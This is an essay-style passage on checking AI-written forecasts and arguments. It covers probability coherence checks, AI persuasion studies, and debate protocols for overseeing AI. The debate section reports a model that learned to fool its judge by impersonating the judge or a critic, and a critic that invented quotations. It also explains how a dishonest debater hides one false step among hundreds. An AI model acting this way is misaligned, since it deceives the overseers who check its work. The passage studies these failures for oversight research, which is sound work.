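The researchers counted a score of 0.01 or more as a failure. Answers of 0.89 and 0.01 also add up to ten points less than 1, but they score 0.057 because the measure is more sensitive near 0 and 1. The answers of 0.3 and 0.4 that lost the model 10 cents narrowly fail, with a score of 0.011.

The table lists the ten checks, how often o1-mini failed each one on the market questions, and the correlation between violations and Brier scores across forecasters. A positive correlation means forecasters with larger violations were less accurate.

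| Check | Rule | o1-mini failed | Correlation, market questions | Correlation, news questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 58% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of A get the same probability | 56% | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | If A implies B, P(A) ≤ P(B) | 27% | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And-or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 65% | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| And | P(A and B) is at most the smaller of P(A) and P(B), and at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 | 24% | 0.68 | 0.54 |
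| Or | P(A or B) is at least the larger of P(A) and P(B), and at most their sum | 48% | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) | 60% | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 41% | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Double conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) = P(A, B and C) | 30% | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B) | 47% | 0.20 | −0.11 |

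The conditional checks tracked accuracy best, which helps anyone reviewing a chain of conditional probabilities. Part of the correlation exists because stronger models are better in general. But errors on a general knowledge exam correlated with Brier scores at 0.55 on the market questions and 0.38 on the news questions, so the conditional checks seem to add information beyond general ability. With few forecasters and ten checks, some correlations will be high by chance. The conditional checks are more believable than the rest because they did well on both sets of questions, while the correlation for the negation check fell from 0.60 on one set to −0.36 on the other.

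### Removing the violations didn't improve the forecasts

The trader's new prices form a coherent forecast. In the example, they replace 0.5 and 0.6 with 0.45 and 0.55. Paleka and colleagues therefore built a forecaster that generates linked questions, answers them with GPT-4o-mini and reports the trader's price instead of the model's first answer. It can also repeat the procedure on its own output.

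Correcting the forecaster's probabilities for negation or paraphrase made them more coherent on that check, and each repetition of the correction made them more so. The forecaster could also improve on both checks at once. But it didn't reliably improve on checks it hadn't been corrected for, or become more accurate.

These were small experiments on an old model, but there is reason to expect the same from newer ones, because the correction moves the probabilities until they agree without any evidence about which was wrong. It is also easy to be coherent without being accurate. A forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes the negation, paraphrase and expected-evidence checks perfectly.

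### How coherent are current models?

*Latent Coherence* (Potash, October 2026) tested seven recent models on the law of total probability, which extends the expected-evidence check to any number of cases. The cases were the possible states of something the model had to infer rather than observe directly.

In one item, three sources reported on whether an invented textile plant would close. The model had to infer from the sources' track records whether one newspaper was careful or careless. The right answers were a 25.8% chance that the newspaper was careful, an 11.4% chance of closure if it was, and a 37.4% chance if it wasn't. The right overall chance of closure was therefore 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. Potash asked for every probability in a separate call, so the model couldn't adjust one answer to fit another. Other items involved a pump fault, batteries charged in different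 ways, and factual claims with several parts, in which invented names replaced the real ones.

Potash used log-odds to measure the gap between a model's direct answer and the answer assembled from its parts. The log-odds of a probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 at 50%, about 1.1 at 75% and about −4.6 at 1%. On this scale, going from 1% to 2% is as big a move as 33% to 50%. This suits risk estimates, because doubling a small probability can change a decision. A gap of 0.37, the largest average in the study, is the difference between 50% and 59%, or between 6% and 8.5%.

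A gap can come from noise, since models answer differently when the wording changes. Potash asked some items in three wordings. If an item's gaps are +0.4, −0.4 and 0, they average to zero and reflect only noise. If they are 0.3, 0.35 and 0.25, the disagreement persists across wordings. To estimate the persistent part, Potash squared each item's average gap, averaged those squares over items, subtracted the amount expected from noise when averaging three wordings, and took the square root.

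| Model | Mean gap | Persistent gap (95% interval) | Noise from rewording | Correlation of gap with error | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 (0.02–0.13) | 0.16 | 0.62 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 (0.00–0.14) | 0.34 | 0.50 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 (0.10–0.40) | 0.30 | 0.53 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 (0.00–0.32) | 0.51 | 0.57 | 7,200 |
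| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 (0.10–0.40) | 0.50 | 0.49 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 (0.00–0.25) | 0.53 | 0.55 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 (0.15–0.48) | 0.64 | 0.40 | 1,100 |

The top two models' direct and assembled answers differed by less than two percentage points on average. Gemini and GLM had the same mean gap, but GLM's disagreements mostly changed with the wording, so averaging its answers over several rewordings would remove much of the problem. Averaging would help Gemini less, because its disagreements mostly stayed when the wording changed. DeepSeek was almost exact on most items and consistently far off on a few. Its persistent gap is larger than its mean gap because the persistent gap uses squared differences, which give those few items extra weight.

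Haiku's and DeepSeek's direct answers tended to be higher than their assembled ones, and Gemini's tended to be lower. For nearly every model, these tendencies were small compared with the variation between items, so no fixed correction would help much.

All seven models were close to coherent when the records stated every probability and the task was a short calculation. They did worst on the multi-part claims when the records used phrases like "almost always correct" instead of numbers, with a mean gap of 0.80 for Haiku, 0.64 for Gemini and 0.16 for GPT-6.1 Sol. Forecasting memos are much more like this second case.

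The battery items asked for causal probabilities, which the models nearly always distinguished from ordinary conditional probabilities. In one error, DeepSeek gave 67% as the chance that a battery would keep its capacity if someone charged it slowly. That is the rate among batteries that technicians had chosen to charge slowly, many of which came from the better production line. Correctly weighting DeepSeek's own answers about each line gives the right figure, 60.5%.

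### What a gap shows about accuracy

The most useful result for a reviewer is that larger gaps went with larger errors. Within each model, the rank correlation between gap and error ranged from 0.40 to 0.62. When the gap was above 0.5, the direct answer's average error was roughly two to five times as large as when the gap was 0.1 or less. This comparison rests on only two gaps above 0.5 for GPT-6.1 Sol and four for Opus, but the other five models had 16 to 32 each.

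This relation is partly arithmetic. If two answers to the same question are 0.6 apart, at least one of them is off by 0.3 or more. A large gap is therefore a reliable sign of error, but a small gap doesn't show that the answers are accurate, since both can be wrong by the same amount in the same direction.

Potash could also check which answer was more accurate, because the invented items had exact solutions. On large-gap items, the assembled answer was closer to the truth than the direct one 64% of the time for Gemini, but only 28% for Haiku and 38% for DeepSeek. Over all items, it was closer less than half the time for every model. Splitting a question into parts can therefore reveal that two estimates disagree, but not which is more accurate. A reviewer who always prefers the more detailed estimate will sometimes choose the worse one.

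Longer reasoning wasn't associated with greater coherence. The two most coherent models reasoned the least, but other differences between the models could explain this. Comparing three wordings of the same item is fairer because the difficulty stays the same. Answers to the wordings that drew more reasoning were neither more nor less coherent, and the interval around the correlation included zero for every model. This comparison only covers natural variation at one reasoning setting, so a much higher setting might still help.

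The study compares the models on 95 items, and Potash kept only those whose right answers lay between 10% and 90%. It therefore provides little evidence about coherence at probabilities of 1% or below, which many risk arguments arrive at. The three wordings differed only in their opening words, such as "How likely is it that", so rephrasing a forecasting question more freely would probably produce more noise.

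### Questions that nobody can score

Coherence checks matter most for claims that can never be checked against an outcome, such as many claims in philosophy and about future AI. ACCoRD (Assessment of Consistency in Conceptual Reasoning Domains) applies coherence checks to such claims. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes the test, which counts for a fifth of that index. For example, one copy of a model gives P(A), another gives P(A and B), and the test checks that the second answer isn't higher. In other items, the model gives preferences, and the test checks whether the rankings are consistent.

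A model generated nearly 14,000 of these constraints, covering 18 types. The researchers checked and approved the 567 they use for scoring. A score of 100 means perfect consistency. In August 2026 the best model scored well below that, and the researchers were very unsure when models would get close. ACCoRD and Potash's test use different scales, but the results of both fit the pattern that models are least coherent when there is nothing to calculate.

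Cooper and colleagues treat a model's inconsistency on a set of questions as a good sign that its reasoning about them isn't trustworthy by default. It would be even more useful if consistency correlated closely with good judgment, because developers could then reward models for consistency on questions where they have no answer key. People who disagree about whether insects are conscious, for example, can still agree that two wordings of the question should get the same answer.

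There is little evidence for that so far. Oesterheld's *a preliminary experiment regarding consistency as a measure* used a collection of philosophical arguments with expert ratings and 398 slightly reworded versions. Models rated the originals and the rewordings. A model that gives every argument nearly the same rating would automatically look consistent, so Oesterheld divided each model's inconsistency by how much its ratings varied overall.

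Across 32 models, the correlation between inconsistency and poor judgment was 0.19, or 0.38 after Oesterheld removed one outlier. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small model, was among the most consistent. Comparing 116 combinations of prompt and settings for one model, GPT-5 Nano, comes closer to testing whether making a model more consistent improves its judgment. The correlation in that comparison was 0.24, which would account for about 6% of the variation in judgment. For an older model, Claude Haiku 3, it was 0.03.

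### Passing for the wrong reasons

A forecaster can be coherent and still be badly wrong. If the drug system gave each of its four steps a probability of 0.9, the whole chain 0.656, and the chain not occurring 0.344, it would pass every coherence check that applies, but the memo would be far too pessimistic.

Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, show that passing a consistency test can mean little. They compared a model's confidence in its answer to a two-part question with its confidence in the second part once it had the answer to the first. The second task is easier, so confidence should not fall. When asked to state its confidence, a Qwen model broke this rule only 4.9% of the time, because it claimed near-certainty about almost everything. When they measured confidence as the share of 16 repeated answers that agreed, it fell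 31% of the time.

Good calibration doesn't guarantee coherence either. The calibrated forecaster who says 20% every summer in the rationing city would be incoherent if she also gave a 20% chance of no rationing, because the two probabilities should add up to 100%.

A failed check can also mislead. The 31% may mean that the model's beliefs conflict, or that agreement among repeated answers is a poor measure of belief, as Matta and colleagues acknowledge. Some of it is probably chance, since a share based on only 16 answers is imprecise. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) estimated probabilities from the internal states of 12 smaller models instead of from their answers. For simple claims about cities, medicines and word meanings, those probabilities needed only small adjustments to become coherent (medians from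 0.015 to 0.062). So some incoherence may arise when a model converts its internal representation into a stated number, though judging which country a city is in is much easier than forecasting.

Training for consistency also weakens the test, because a system trained this way may have learned to think more carefully or only to make its numbers match. LawZero, a research organisation, proposes a system called Scientist AI whose training penalises conflicting probabilities, and Potash designed the October study with that proposal in mind. *Position* (2026) argues for optimising language models for self-consistency more generally, partly because a model that describes its own behaviour reliably should be easier to oversee, but acknowledges that consistent behaviour and explanations don't by themselves guarantee honesty. A reviewer who knows about the training should give less weight to a pass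 and rely more on base rates.

When beliefs really conflict, coherence requires changing at least one of them, but the conflict doesn't show which one. *Are language models rational?* (2024) points out that the requirement may come with no procedure for making the change.

### Checks for a chain of steps

The reviewer of the drug memo asks the system each question in a new session, with the same evidence attached but without the memo's probabilities. She first asks for the chance of a shortage in several wordings, a few times each. If the answers range from 5% to 8%, a mismatch of two percentage points elsewhere may be noise.

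She then checks the memo's conditional probabilities. The first two steps imply a 30% chance that the plant halts and the rivals can't fill the gap, so she asks the system directly for the probability that both happen. She does the same for the first three steps, which imply 15%, and for all four, which imply 6%. The direct answers must also never rise as she adds steps. If the system gives 30% for two steps and 35% for three, a trader could bet at those odds and profit whatever happened.

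Total probability is the best check on what the memo leaves out. She asks for the chance of a shortage by any route if the plant halts, and again if it keeps running. Suppose the system answers 16% and 5%. The memo puts the chance of a halt at 50%, so these answers imply an overall chance of 10.5%, but the memo gives 6%. The gap is 0.61 in log-odds, in the range where the models in Potash's study made much larger errors. It arises because the memo gave other routes to a shortage zero probability, while the system's 5% answer for a plant that keeps running allows for them.

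The 25% and the 12% are harder to reconcile. They are 0.89 apart in log-odds, and she first checks whether the gap remains after rewording. If it does, she needs evidence that supports one number more than the other, rather than just splitting the difference as the trader's prices do. Of the 6 comparable plants that halted, 2 went on to cause shortages that reached hospitals. That result is a little over twice as likely if the true chance is 25% than if it is 12%. Six cases are few, but they favour the higher figure, and so favour buying extra stock.

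## What should a persuasive argument count for when no flaw has been found?

Suppose a wholesaler hears that the hospital group may buy extra stock and sends it another AI-written memo, arguing that the antibiotic plant will close permanently within two years. Before reading the memo, the reviewer put the chance of this at 10%. She checks the memo's premises, steps and probabilities, finds no flaw, and now has to decide how far to raise her estimate.

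### What the existence of an argument shows

Evidence supports a claim to the extent that it is likelier if the claim is true than if it is false. The ratio of those two probabilities, called the likelihood ratio, multiplies the odds of the claim. Suppose the system can write a case that the reviewer can't fault for 95% of true claims like this one and for 80% of false ones. Then

odds after reading = (10/90) × (95/80) = 0.13,

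which is a probability of about 12%. If the system could do this for only 10% of false claims, the same memo would take her to 51%.

dkl9 (2023) argues in *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero* that a convincing argument counts for a little even if its writer had settled on the conclusion beforehand, because a convincing case for something false is usually hard to write. This also applies to arguments by AI systems, but they count for less as the systems get better at defending false claims, and for more if the reader is good at finding flaws. A reviewer can estimate how often she finds no flaw in a system's arguments for true claims and for false ones. A colleague has the system argue for 20 claims known to be true and 20 known to be false, and she counts the arguments of each kind in which she finds no flaw.

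These percentages reflect only the fact that a convincing memo exists. Its contents can be much stronger evidence. If the memo quotes a real closure notice, for example, she hardly needs the rest of the argument.

### How the evidence was selected

True facts can mislead if the writer picked them to fit the conclusion. Suppose 20 independent facts about the plant are public. Each has a 60% chance of pointing towards closure if the plant is going to close, and a 40% chance if it isn't. The memo contains five of these facts, all pointing towards closure.

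If the system picked the five facts at random, the likelihood ratio is (0.6/0.4)⁵, or 7.6, and the reviewer should raise her probability that the plant will close from 10% to 46%. If it searched all 20 for five that fit, she has learned only that at least five such facts exist, which is almost certain if the plant is going to close and 95% likely if it isn't. The ratio is then 1.05, and she should raise her probability only to 10.5%.

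The number of drafts matters in the same way. Suppose a single memo has a 50% chance of convincing her if the claim is true and a 20% chance if it is false. If the wholesaler had only one memo written and it convinces her, her probability that the claim is true should be 22%. But if he had ten written and sent the best, the chance that at least one would convince her is 99.9% for a true claim and 89% for a false one, so being convinced should bring her only to 11%.

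She should also find out whether the wholesaler or the system chose the conclusion. If the wholesaler told the system to argue for a closure, the conclusion is no evidence about the plant. If the wholesaler asked an open question, and the system answers such questions correctly 80% of the time, the conclusion alone has a likelihood ratio of 4 and raises her probability of a closure to 31%. Both prompts could produce the same memo, so she needs to see the prompt as well as the log.

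If the wholesaler won't share the prompt, she can ask the same system for the strongest argument that the plant will stay open. There are then four possible results, and their probabilities follow from the earlier 95% and 80% if we assume that one argument's success doesn't affect the other's.

| Which case convinces her | How often, if the plant will close | How often, if it will stay open | 10% becomes |
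|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 76% | 76% | 10% |
| Only the case for closure | 19% | 4% | 35% |
| Only the case for staying open | 4% | 19% | 2% |
| Neither | 1% | 1% | 10% |

Most of the time she ends up back at 10%, which is useful if the first memo had moved her estimate well past that. When only one case convinces her, she learns far more than she could from a single memo.

### Experiments on AI persuasion

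*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi et al., 2025) measured how often people accept right and wrong answers when an AI argues for them. In the study, 888 people took a quiz of ten questions with two possible answers each, including some forecasting questions. Some took it alone, while others chatted with a paid human or with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers and knew the advice might be unhelpful.

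| Who argued | Chose the right answer when the persuader argued for it | Chose the wrong answer when the persuader argued for it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 70.2% | 29.8% | 2.4 |
| Paid human | 78.0% | 37.6% | 2.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 44.9% | 1.8 |

The last column is the likelihood ratio of a quiz taker's agreement. Claude was more persuasive than the paid humans in both directions, but it raised acceptance of wrong answers by more than acceptance of right ones. Someone's agreement after talking to Claude was therefore weaker evidence that the answer was right than the same person's unaided opinion. In a follow-up with DeepSeek v3 and a different mix of questions, the ratio was 3.0 for people working alone and 2.0 for people who talked to the model.

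People agreed with Claude's wrong answers less often as the quiz went on, by about 1.6 percentage points per question. Quiz takers who had stayed at least 80% confident in a right answer while Claude argued against it agreed with Claude less afterwards, 60.5% of the time compared with 72.6%. The drop was close to zero for human persuaders in the same situation. This analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that people discount an AI's arguments once they have caught it defending something false. Readers of forecasts about 2040 rarely get the chance to catch this, which is another reason to test the system on settled claims.

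Liu and colleagues also found that Claude used more words such as "completely" and "totally", which accounted for part of its advantage. This finding is tentative because they counted the words without looking at their context in the chats. But confident wording is easy to add to any claim, so a reviewer can have another model rewrite a memo in neutral language before she reads it.

These were 2024 models, and newer ones may defend false claims better. But the researchers banned quiz takers from searching the web, which a reviewer can do. AI's advantage over humans may also not carry over to written memos. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no consistent difference between AI and human persuaders across studies, and that conversations persuaded people more than single messages did. For a reviewer, how AI compares with human writers matters less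 than how persuasive true claims are compared with false ones, which few of these studies measure.

### When weak evidence counts against a claim

Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009), in *Damned by Faint Praise*, asked 95 students whether a fictional applicant called James should get a place to study mathematics, then showed them a reference. When James's maths teacher wrote only that he was punctual and tried to look smart, the ratings fell. When a tutor who met James once a term wrote the same thing, the ratings barely changed. When the teacher had already praised James's mathematics, adding the remark about punctuality raised the ratings.

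The explanation is that a maths teacher would know if James were good at maths and would want to mention it. The teacher's silence is therefore evidence, much like a thorough search that finds nothing. If h is "James is good at maths" and n is "the reference does not mention his maths", the silence counts against him whenever

P(n given h) < P(n given not h).

The students' own probabilities support this account only moderately. These probabilities predicted the final ratings with a correlation of 0.43. But 58 of the 62 students who had read only the weak reference gave probabilities that satisfied the inequality, including most of those who read the tutor's version, whose ratings hardly moved.

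Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, tested the idea with a simpler game. A contestant sees five sticks, each between 1 and 9 inches long, and shows one to a judge. The contestant wins if the judge decides that the five average more than 5 inches. Suppose every whole number of inches is equally likely, and the contestant shows a 6-inch stick. If contestants pick at random, the expected average of the five is 5.2 inches. If they always show their longest stick, no other stick is longer than 6 inches, and the expected average drops to about 3.8.

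Of the 723 people who played, two thirds expected contestants to show their strongest evidence. In that group, weak evidence backfired, leaving the average belief in the contestant's side at 34.7 on a scale where 50 means undecided. Among the rest, the average was 50.1. The researchers didn't assign these expectations at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways, but the result matches the theory.

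Suppose the best evidence in the wholesaler's memo is that the plant has stopped advertising jobs, which on its own has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. The owner also publishes accounts, which would show signs of a closure 60% of the time if one were coming and 5% of the time if not. A system that had read the accounts and was trying to prove its case would have cited any such signs. The memo cites none, and that omission has a likelihood ratio of 40/95, or 0.42. Together the two ratios lower the reviewer's probability of closure from 10% to 6.6%, even though everything in the memo is true and points towards closure.

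If the log shows that the system never opened the accounts, she can't infer anything from the omission, and the job adverts raise her estimate to 14%. The omission is also weaker evidence if the system was told to write a short, balanced summary, because it may have left out strong evidence to save space or keep the balance. A system that invents evidence will rarely leave a gap, so she has to check the sources before she can infer anything from what is present or missing.

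### One bad step among hundreds

A very long argument can have a false conclusion even when the reviewer can see every step. AI safety researchers found this problem while studying debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors. In debate, two systems argue for opposing answers and narrow their dispute to one small claim that a weaker judge can check. Researchers hope that an honest debater can always lead the judge to the flaw in a false argument.

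*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes tests in which people debated physics questions. A debater with the wrong answer could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither the opponent nor the judge could find. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument.

Barnes and Christiano's simplest example uses a very large number. A fast test shows that the number has factors, but doesn't find them. A dishonest debater claims that it has none, because it has no prime factor below some value X and none above X. At least one of those statements is false. The honest debater can prove that much, but can't say which, because anyone who could reliably tell would be able to find the factors. Judges might learn to distrust this kind of argument, but in the physics debates Barnes and Christiano saw no obvious way to tell the dishonest arguments from honest ones, which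 were also long and could also fail because of a single error.

A debater can defend any false claim F by picking a statement A that seems about as likely to be true as false, and asserting both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false. If A is true, it is "if A, then F", because F is false. Otherwise, it is "A". The debater then defends each assertion with two more of the same kind. After nine rounds there are 512 assertions, and only one is false.

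Random checks are nearly useless here. A reviewer who checks 20 of the 512 steps has a 4% chance of reaching the false one, and she needs to check 256 for an even chance. If she initially thought there was a 50% chance that the argument had such a flaw, finding no error in 20 steps should lower that only to 49%. Random checks work against careless arguments. If one step in ten were wrong, 20 checks would find at least one error about 88% of the time.

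Checking every step doesn't fully solve the problem either, because a reviewer who wrongly rejects 1% of good steps will reject about five good steps in an argument with 500 of them, along with the bad one. Barnes and Christiano found that judges often had to be at least 99% confident about a single small claim to side with the honest debater, and thought this was probably unreasonable to expect.

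They concluded that people can trust an argument only if it is short enough for a search to find any single flaw, or robust enough to survive a few. The telephone survey discussed earlier is robust because "at least 600 are Democrats" remains true when several answers are wrong, but an argument that depends on every step in a chain of events fails if one step is wrong. Their evidence is incomplete, because they hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws.

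A reviewer can reject a conclusion without finding the bad step in the argument for it. A fast primality test, for example, can show that a large number has factors without revealing what they are. Similarly, a good base rate can justify a low forecast even when a 500-step argument for a high one has no visible fault.

### How prover-estimator debate works

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules of debate so that the honest side no longer has to find the flaw. One system, the prover, gives an answer and splits its argument into subclaims. The other, the estimator, only assigns probabilities to them.

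1. The prover states whether the main claim is true, and the estimator gives a probability that it is. The prover earns a small reward that is larger, on average, the more the estimator agrees with it.
2. The prover declares the estimator's figure too high, too low or about right. It then splits the claim into a few subclaims that would settle it.
3. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
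4. A program works out what those probabilities imply for the claim and compares the result with the estimator's earlier figure. If the prover named the direction of the discrepancy correctly, it gains an amount proportional to the discrepancy and the estimator loses the same amount. If it named the wrong direction, the prover pays.
5. The prover picks one subclaim, and the two systems repeat steps 2 to 4 on it.
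6. When the subclaim is small enough, a human judges it. The program compares the estimator's last figure with the human's judgment.

Suppose the estimator gives a claim a probability of 0.9, but its probabilities for the subclaims imply 0.5. A prover that declared 0.9 too high gains 0.4, and one that declared it too low loses 0.4. The program also multiplies the stakes by a fixed factor each round, so an honest prover that loses early can recover when a later round or the human exposes the estimator's error.

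Suppose a dishonest prover splits a false claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither system can identify the false one. The estimator can assign each subclaim a 90% probability and still assign 0% to all ten being true. To earn a reward, the prover has to pick a subclaim for which 90% is badly wrong. It will probably pick a true one, for which 90% is only ten points too low. If it obfuscates again in the next round, the error shrinks to about one point. The prover then earns almost no reward, even though neither system has found the false subclaim.

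The main theorem has two parts. The first concerns an honest prover. It assumes that the prover can answer every subclaim correctly and that its argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims create only limited doubt about the conclusion. More exactly, if each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most ρε. With d levels of splitting, the honest prover then earns an average of at least

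1/ρ^(d+1),

whatever the estimator does.

The other part limits the reward any prover can get, and it doesn't require stability. For every prover there is an estimator, needing only moderately more computation, that limits the prover's average reward to about 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions the prover answers correctly. A prover therefore has to give correct answers to get the highest reward.

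For a chain that needs all ten of its subclaims, ρ is 10, because their uncertainties add up. Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast this with the claim that most studies find a drug effective, when two thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn that majority, so ρ is 4. The number of debates needed before training gets a useful signal grows roughly as ρᵈ, where d is the number of levels of splitting. With three levels, training needs about 64 debates when ρ is 4 and 1,000 when ρ is 10. Splitting a claim into ten three times also produces 1,000 endpoints, so for a chain that needs every link, the method does no better than checking endpoints at random. The method also rejects correct arguments that are too fragile.

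The guarantee covers average rewards over many questions, so it doesn't establish that the verdict of any one debate is correct. It also assumes that the human's final judgments are right. The proof shows that a suitable estimator exists, but constructs it using the true answers, so it doesn't provide a way to train one. An early preprint had an error in its main theorem, caused by its definition of stability. The July 2026 version corrects the error.

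### What happened when researchers trained debaters

*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) describes the first attempt to train language models with prover-estimator debate, using questions about long passages of text. The models didn't learn, as the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% and the prover hardly changed. The prover's subclaims often had little to do with the claim it was splitting. Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and the way such training works. However, their models had only 1 to 8 billion parameters, their debates were shallow, and they didn't test obfuscated arguments. They say that their results don't refute the method.

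A simpler kind of debate has worked better. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model at Google DeepMind to solve competition mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as judge. When the judge saw only the solution, the trained model learned to fool it. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or a critic, and accuracy fell while the judge's scores kept rising.

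The researchers then trained the same model to also act as a critic, and rewarded the critic when the judge rejected a solution. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near there. It peaked at 72.6% without the critic and reached 77.3% with training on the correct answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between those two.

Early in training, the critic often conceded that a solution was right, but later it rarely did, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions. An objection from a critic that almost always objects is weak evidence of an error, for the same reason that the wholesaler's memo is weak evidence of a closure. In early experiments without a word limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing at length, so Kenton and colleagues had to restrict it to 150 words or fewer. The limit solved that problem but left less room to explain subtle errors. When they weakened the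 judge, the critic often made up quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply to the critic made the weak judge more reliable.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, an account of the same study for general readers, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that they keep only the solver's first answer after training. Their results are therefore about producing better answers, and don't show that a reader will judge better after watching two models argue. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) come closer to testing this in *When does debate help a weak judge?* On code, logic and mathematics problems, debate between stronger models helped a weaker AI judge more than a single adviser did, but only if the judge was above a certain level of ability. For instance, debate helped more when Claude Opus 4.6 debated and Opus 4.5 judged.

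These problems all have known answers, but nobody will know for two years whether the antibiotic plant will close. The reviewer can still copy the parts of the design that helped. She can have one system argue that the plant will close and another that it won't, limit both to the same short length, let each reply once, and open every document that either one quotes. If both cases still convince her and no document settles the question, she should keep her estimate close to 10%.

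## How well do human and AI reviewers tell good arguments from bad?

All the checks described so far rely on somebody recognising a good objection. Researchers have tested this ability in two ways. For forecasts that have resolved, they check whether the rationales reviewers rated highly came with more accurate forecasts. Philosophical arguments and forecasts about 2100 have no outcome to check yet, so researchers compare an AI judge's ratings with those of human experts.

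### Comparing rationales with outcomes

From 2011 to 2015, a US intelligence research agency sponsored a forecasting tournament in which people gave probabilities for political events and often wrote a few sentences to explain them. One forecaster gave a 2% chance that six-party talks with North Korea would resume before 2014, reasoning that little time was left and Kim Jong Un had not signalled any willingness to discuss nuclear weapons. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to check the rationales for 55,463 of these forecasts for sixty patterns of reasoning.

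The researchers call the patterns Explanation Quality Markers and describe each one briefly in ordinary language. For example, "statistical reasoning" means using past cases or data, perhaps to derive a base rate, and "simplification bias" means reducing a complex situation to a simplistic view. GPT-4o scored each pattern 0 if it was absent, 1 if the evidence was partial or mixed, and 2 if it was clearly present. A statistical method then combined these scores into one number, using the weights that best predicted accuracy. They always tested the combined score on rationales they hadn't used to set the weights.

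They measured a single forecast's accuracy by how much its Brier score beat the score of the median of up to 11 recent forecasts by other people on the same question. This avoids giving anyone credit for an easy question. For a forecaster, they averaged a similar measure over a season of at least ten questions. The table shows how strongly the markers and two alternatives correlated with accuracy.

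| Rationales | Method | Correlation per forecast | Correlation per forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole tournament | Markers | 0.19 | 0.51 |
| Whole tournament | Older text-analysis software | 0.06 | 0.39 |
| Those with human ratings | Markers | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| Those with human ratings | Human ratings | 0.07 | 0.40 |
| A separate study in 2025 | Markers | 0.16 | 0.46 |
| A separate study in 2025 | Human ratings | 0.19 | 0.33 |

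A correlation of 0.19 is small. If scores and accuracy both followed bell curves, the higher-scoring of two random forecasts would be the more accurate one about 56% of the time. With a correlation of 0.51, the higher-scoring of two forecasters would be the more accurate one 67% of the time. Much of the difference comes from luck, which affects the accuracy of a single forecast much more than a forecaster's average over a season.

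A forecaster's past accuracy is also a weak predictor of how accurate a single forecast will be. When Karvetski and colleagues used one season to predict the next, past accuracy correlated with the accuracy of individual forecasts at 0.13, and the markers at 0.16. Past accuracy was the better predictor of a forecaster's accuracy over a whole season, at 0.70 compared with 0.55 for the markers. The forecaster's track record is therefore worth using when it is available, but the markers need only one rationale.

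Forecasts tended to be more accurate when the probability matched the written reasons and the rationale used concrete facts and addressed timing. They tended to be less accurate when the rationale relied on gut feeling, vague generalities or evidence for only one side, or stated that something would definitely happen. The researchers had predicted in advance whether each pattern would go with better or worse forecasting, and they were right about 34 of the 36 patterns that were clearly linked to forecasters' accuracy. One exception was "wallowing in uncertainty", which they had expected to go with poor forecasting but was linked to slightly better forecasting.

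The markers are much more useful for identifying poor forecasts than excellent ones. Karvetski's team sorted the forecasts into nine equal groups by their combined score. The lowest group's Brier scores were 0.13 worse than the crowd's on average, while the third-lowest group's were only 0.04 worse. Accuracy improved by just 0.01 across the middle three groups and 0.02 across the top three. The score can therefore help readers decide which forecasts to distrust, but it gives them little reason to prefer a high-scoring forecast to an average one.

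These rationales were also short, with a median of 35 words. Ten of the sixty patterns each appeared in fewer than 1% of them, so the researchers left those patterns out of the analysis. The ten include breaking a question into parts, testing how sensitive the answer is to an assumption, and assessing a source's credibility. A reviewer of the drug memo spends most of her time on these tasks, but the study provides no evidence on whether doing them well makes a forecast more accurate.

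The correlations don't show that the patterns cause accuracy either. In the tournament, people randomly assigned to training in probability wrote rationales that scored higher on statistical reasoning and use of facts, so the markers reflect real changes in how people write about a forecast. But adding a base rate to a finished rationale wouldn't improve the forecast itself.

### What human raters reward

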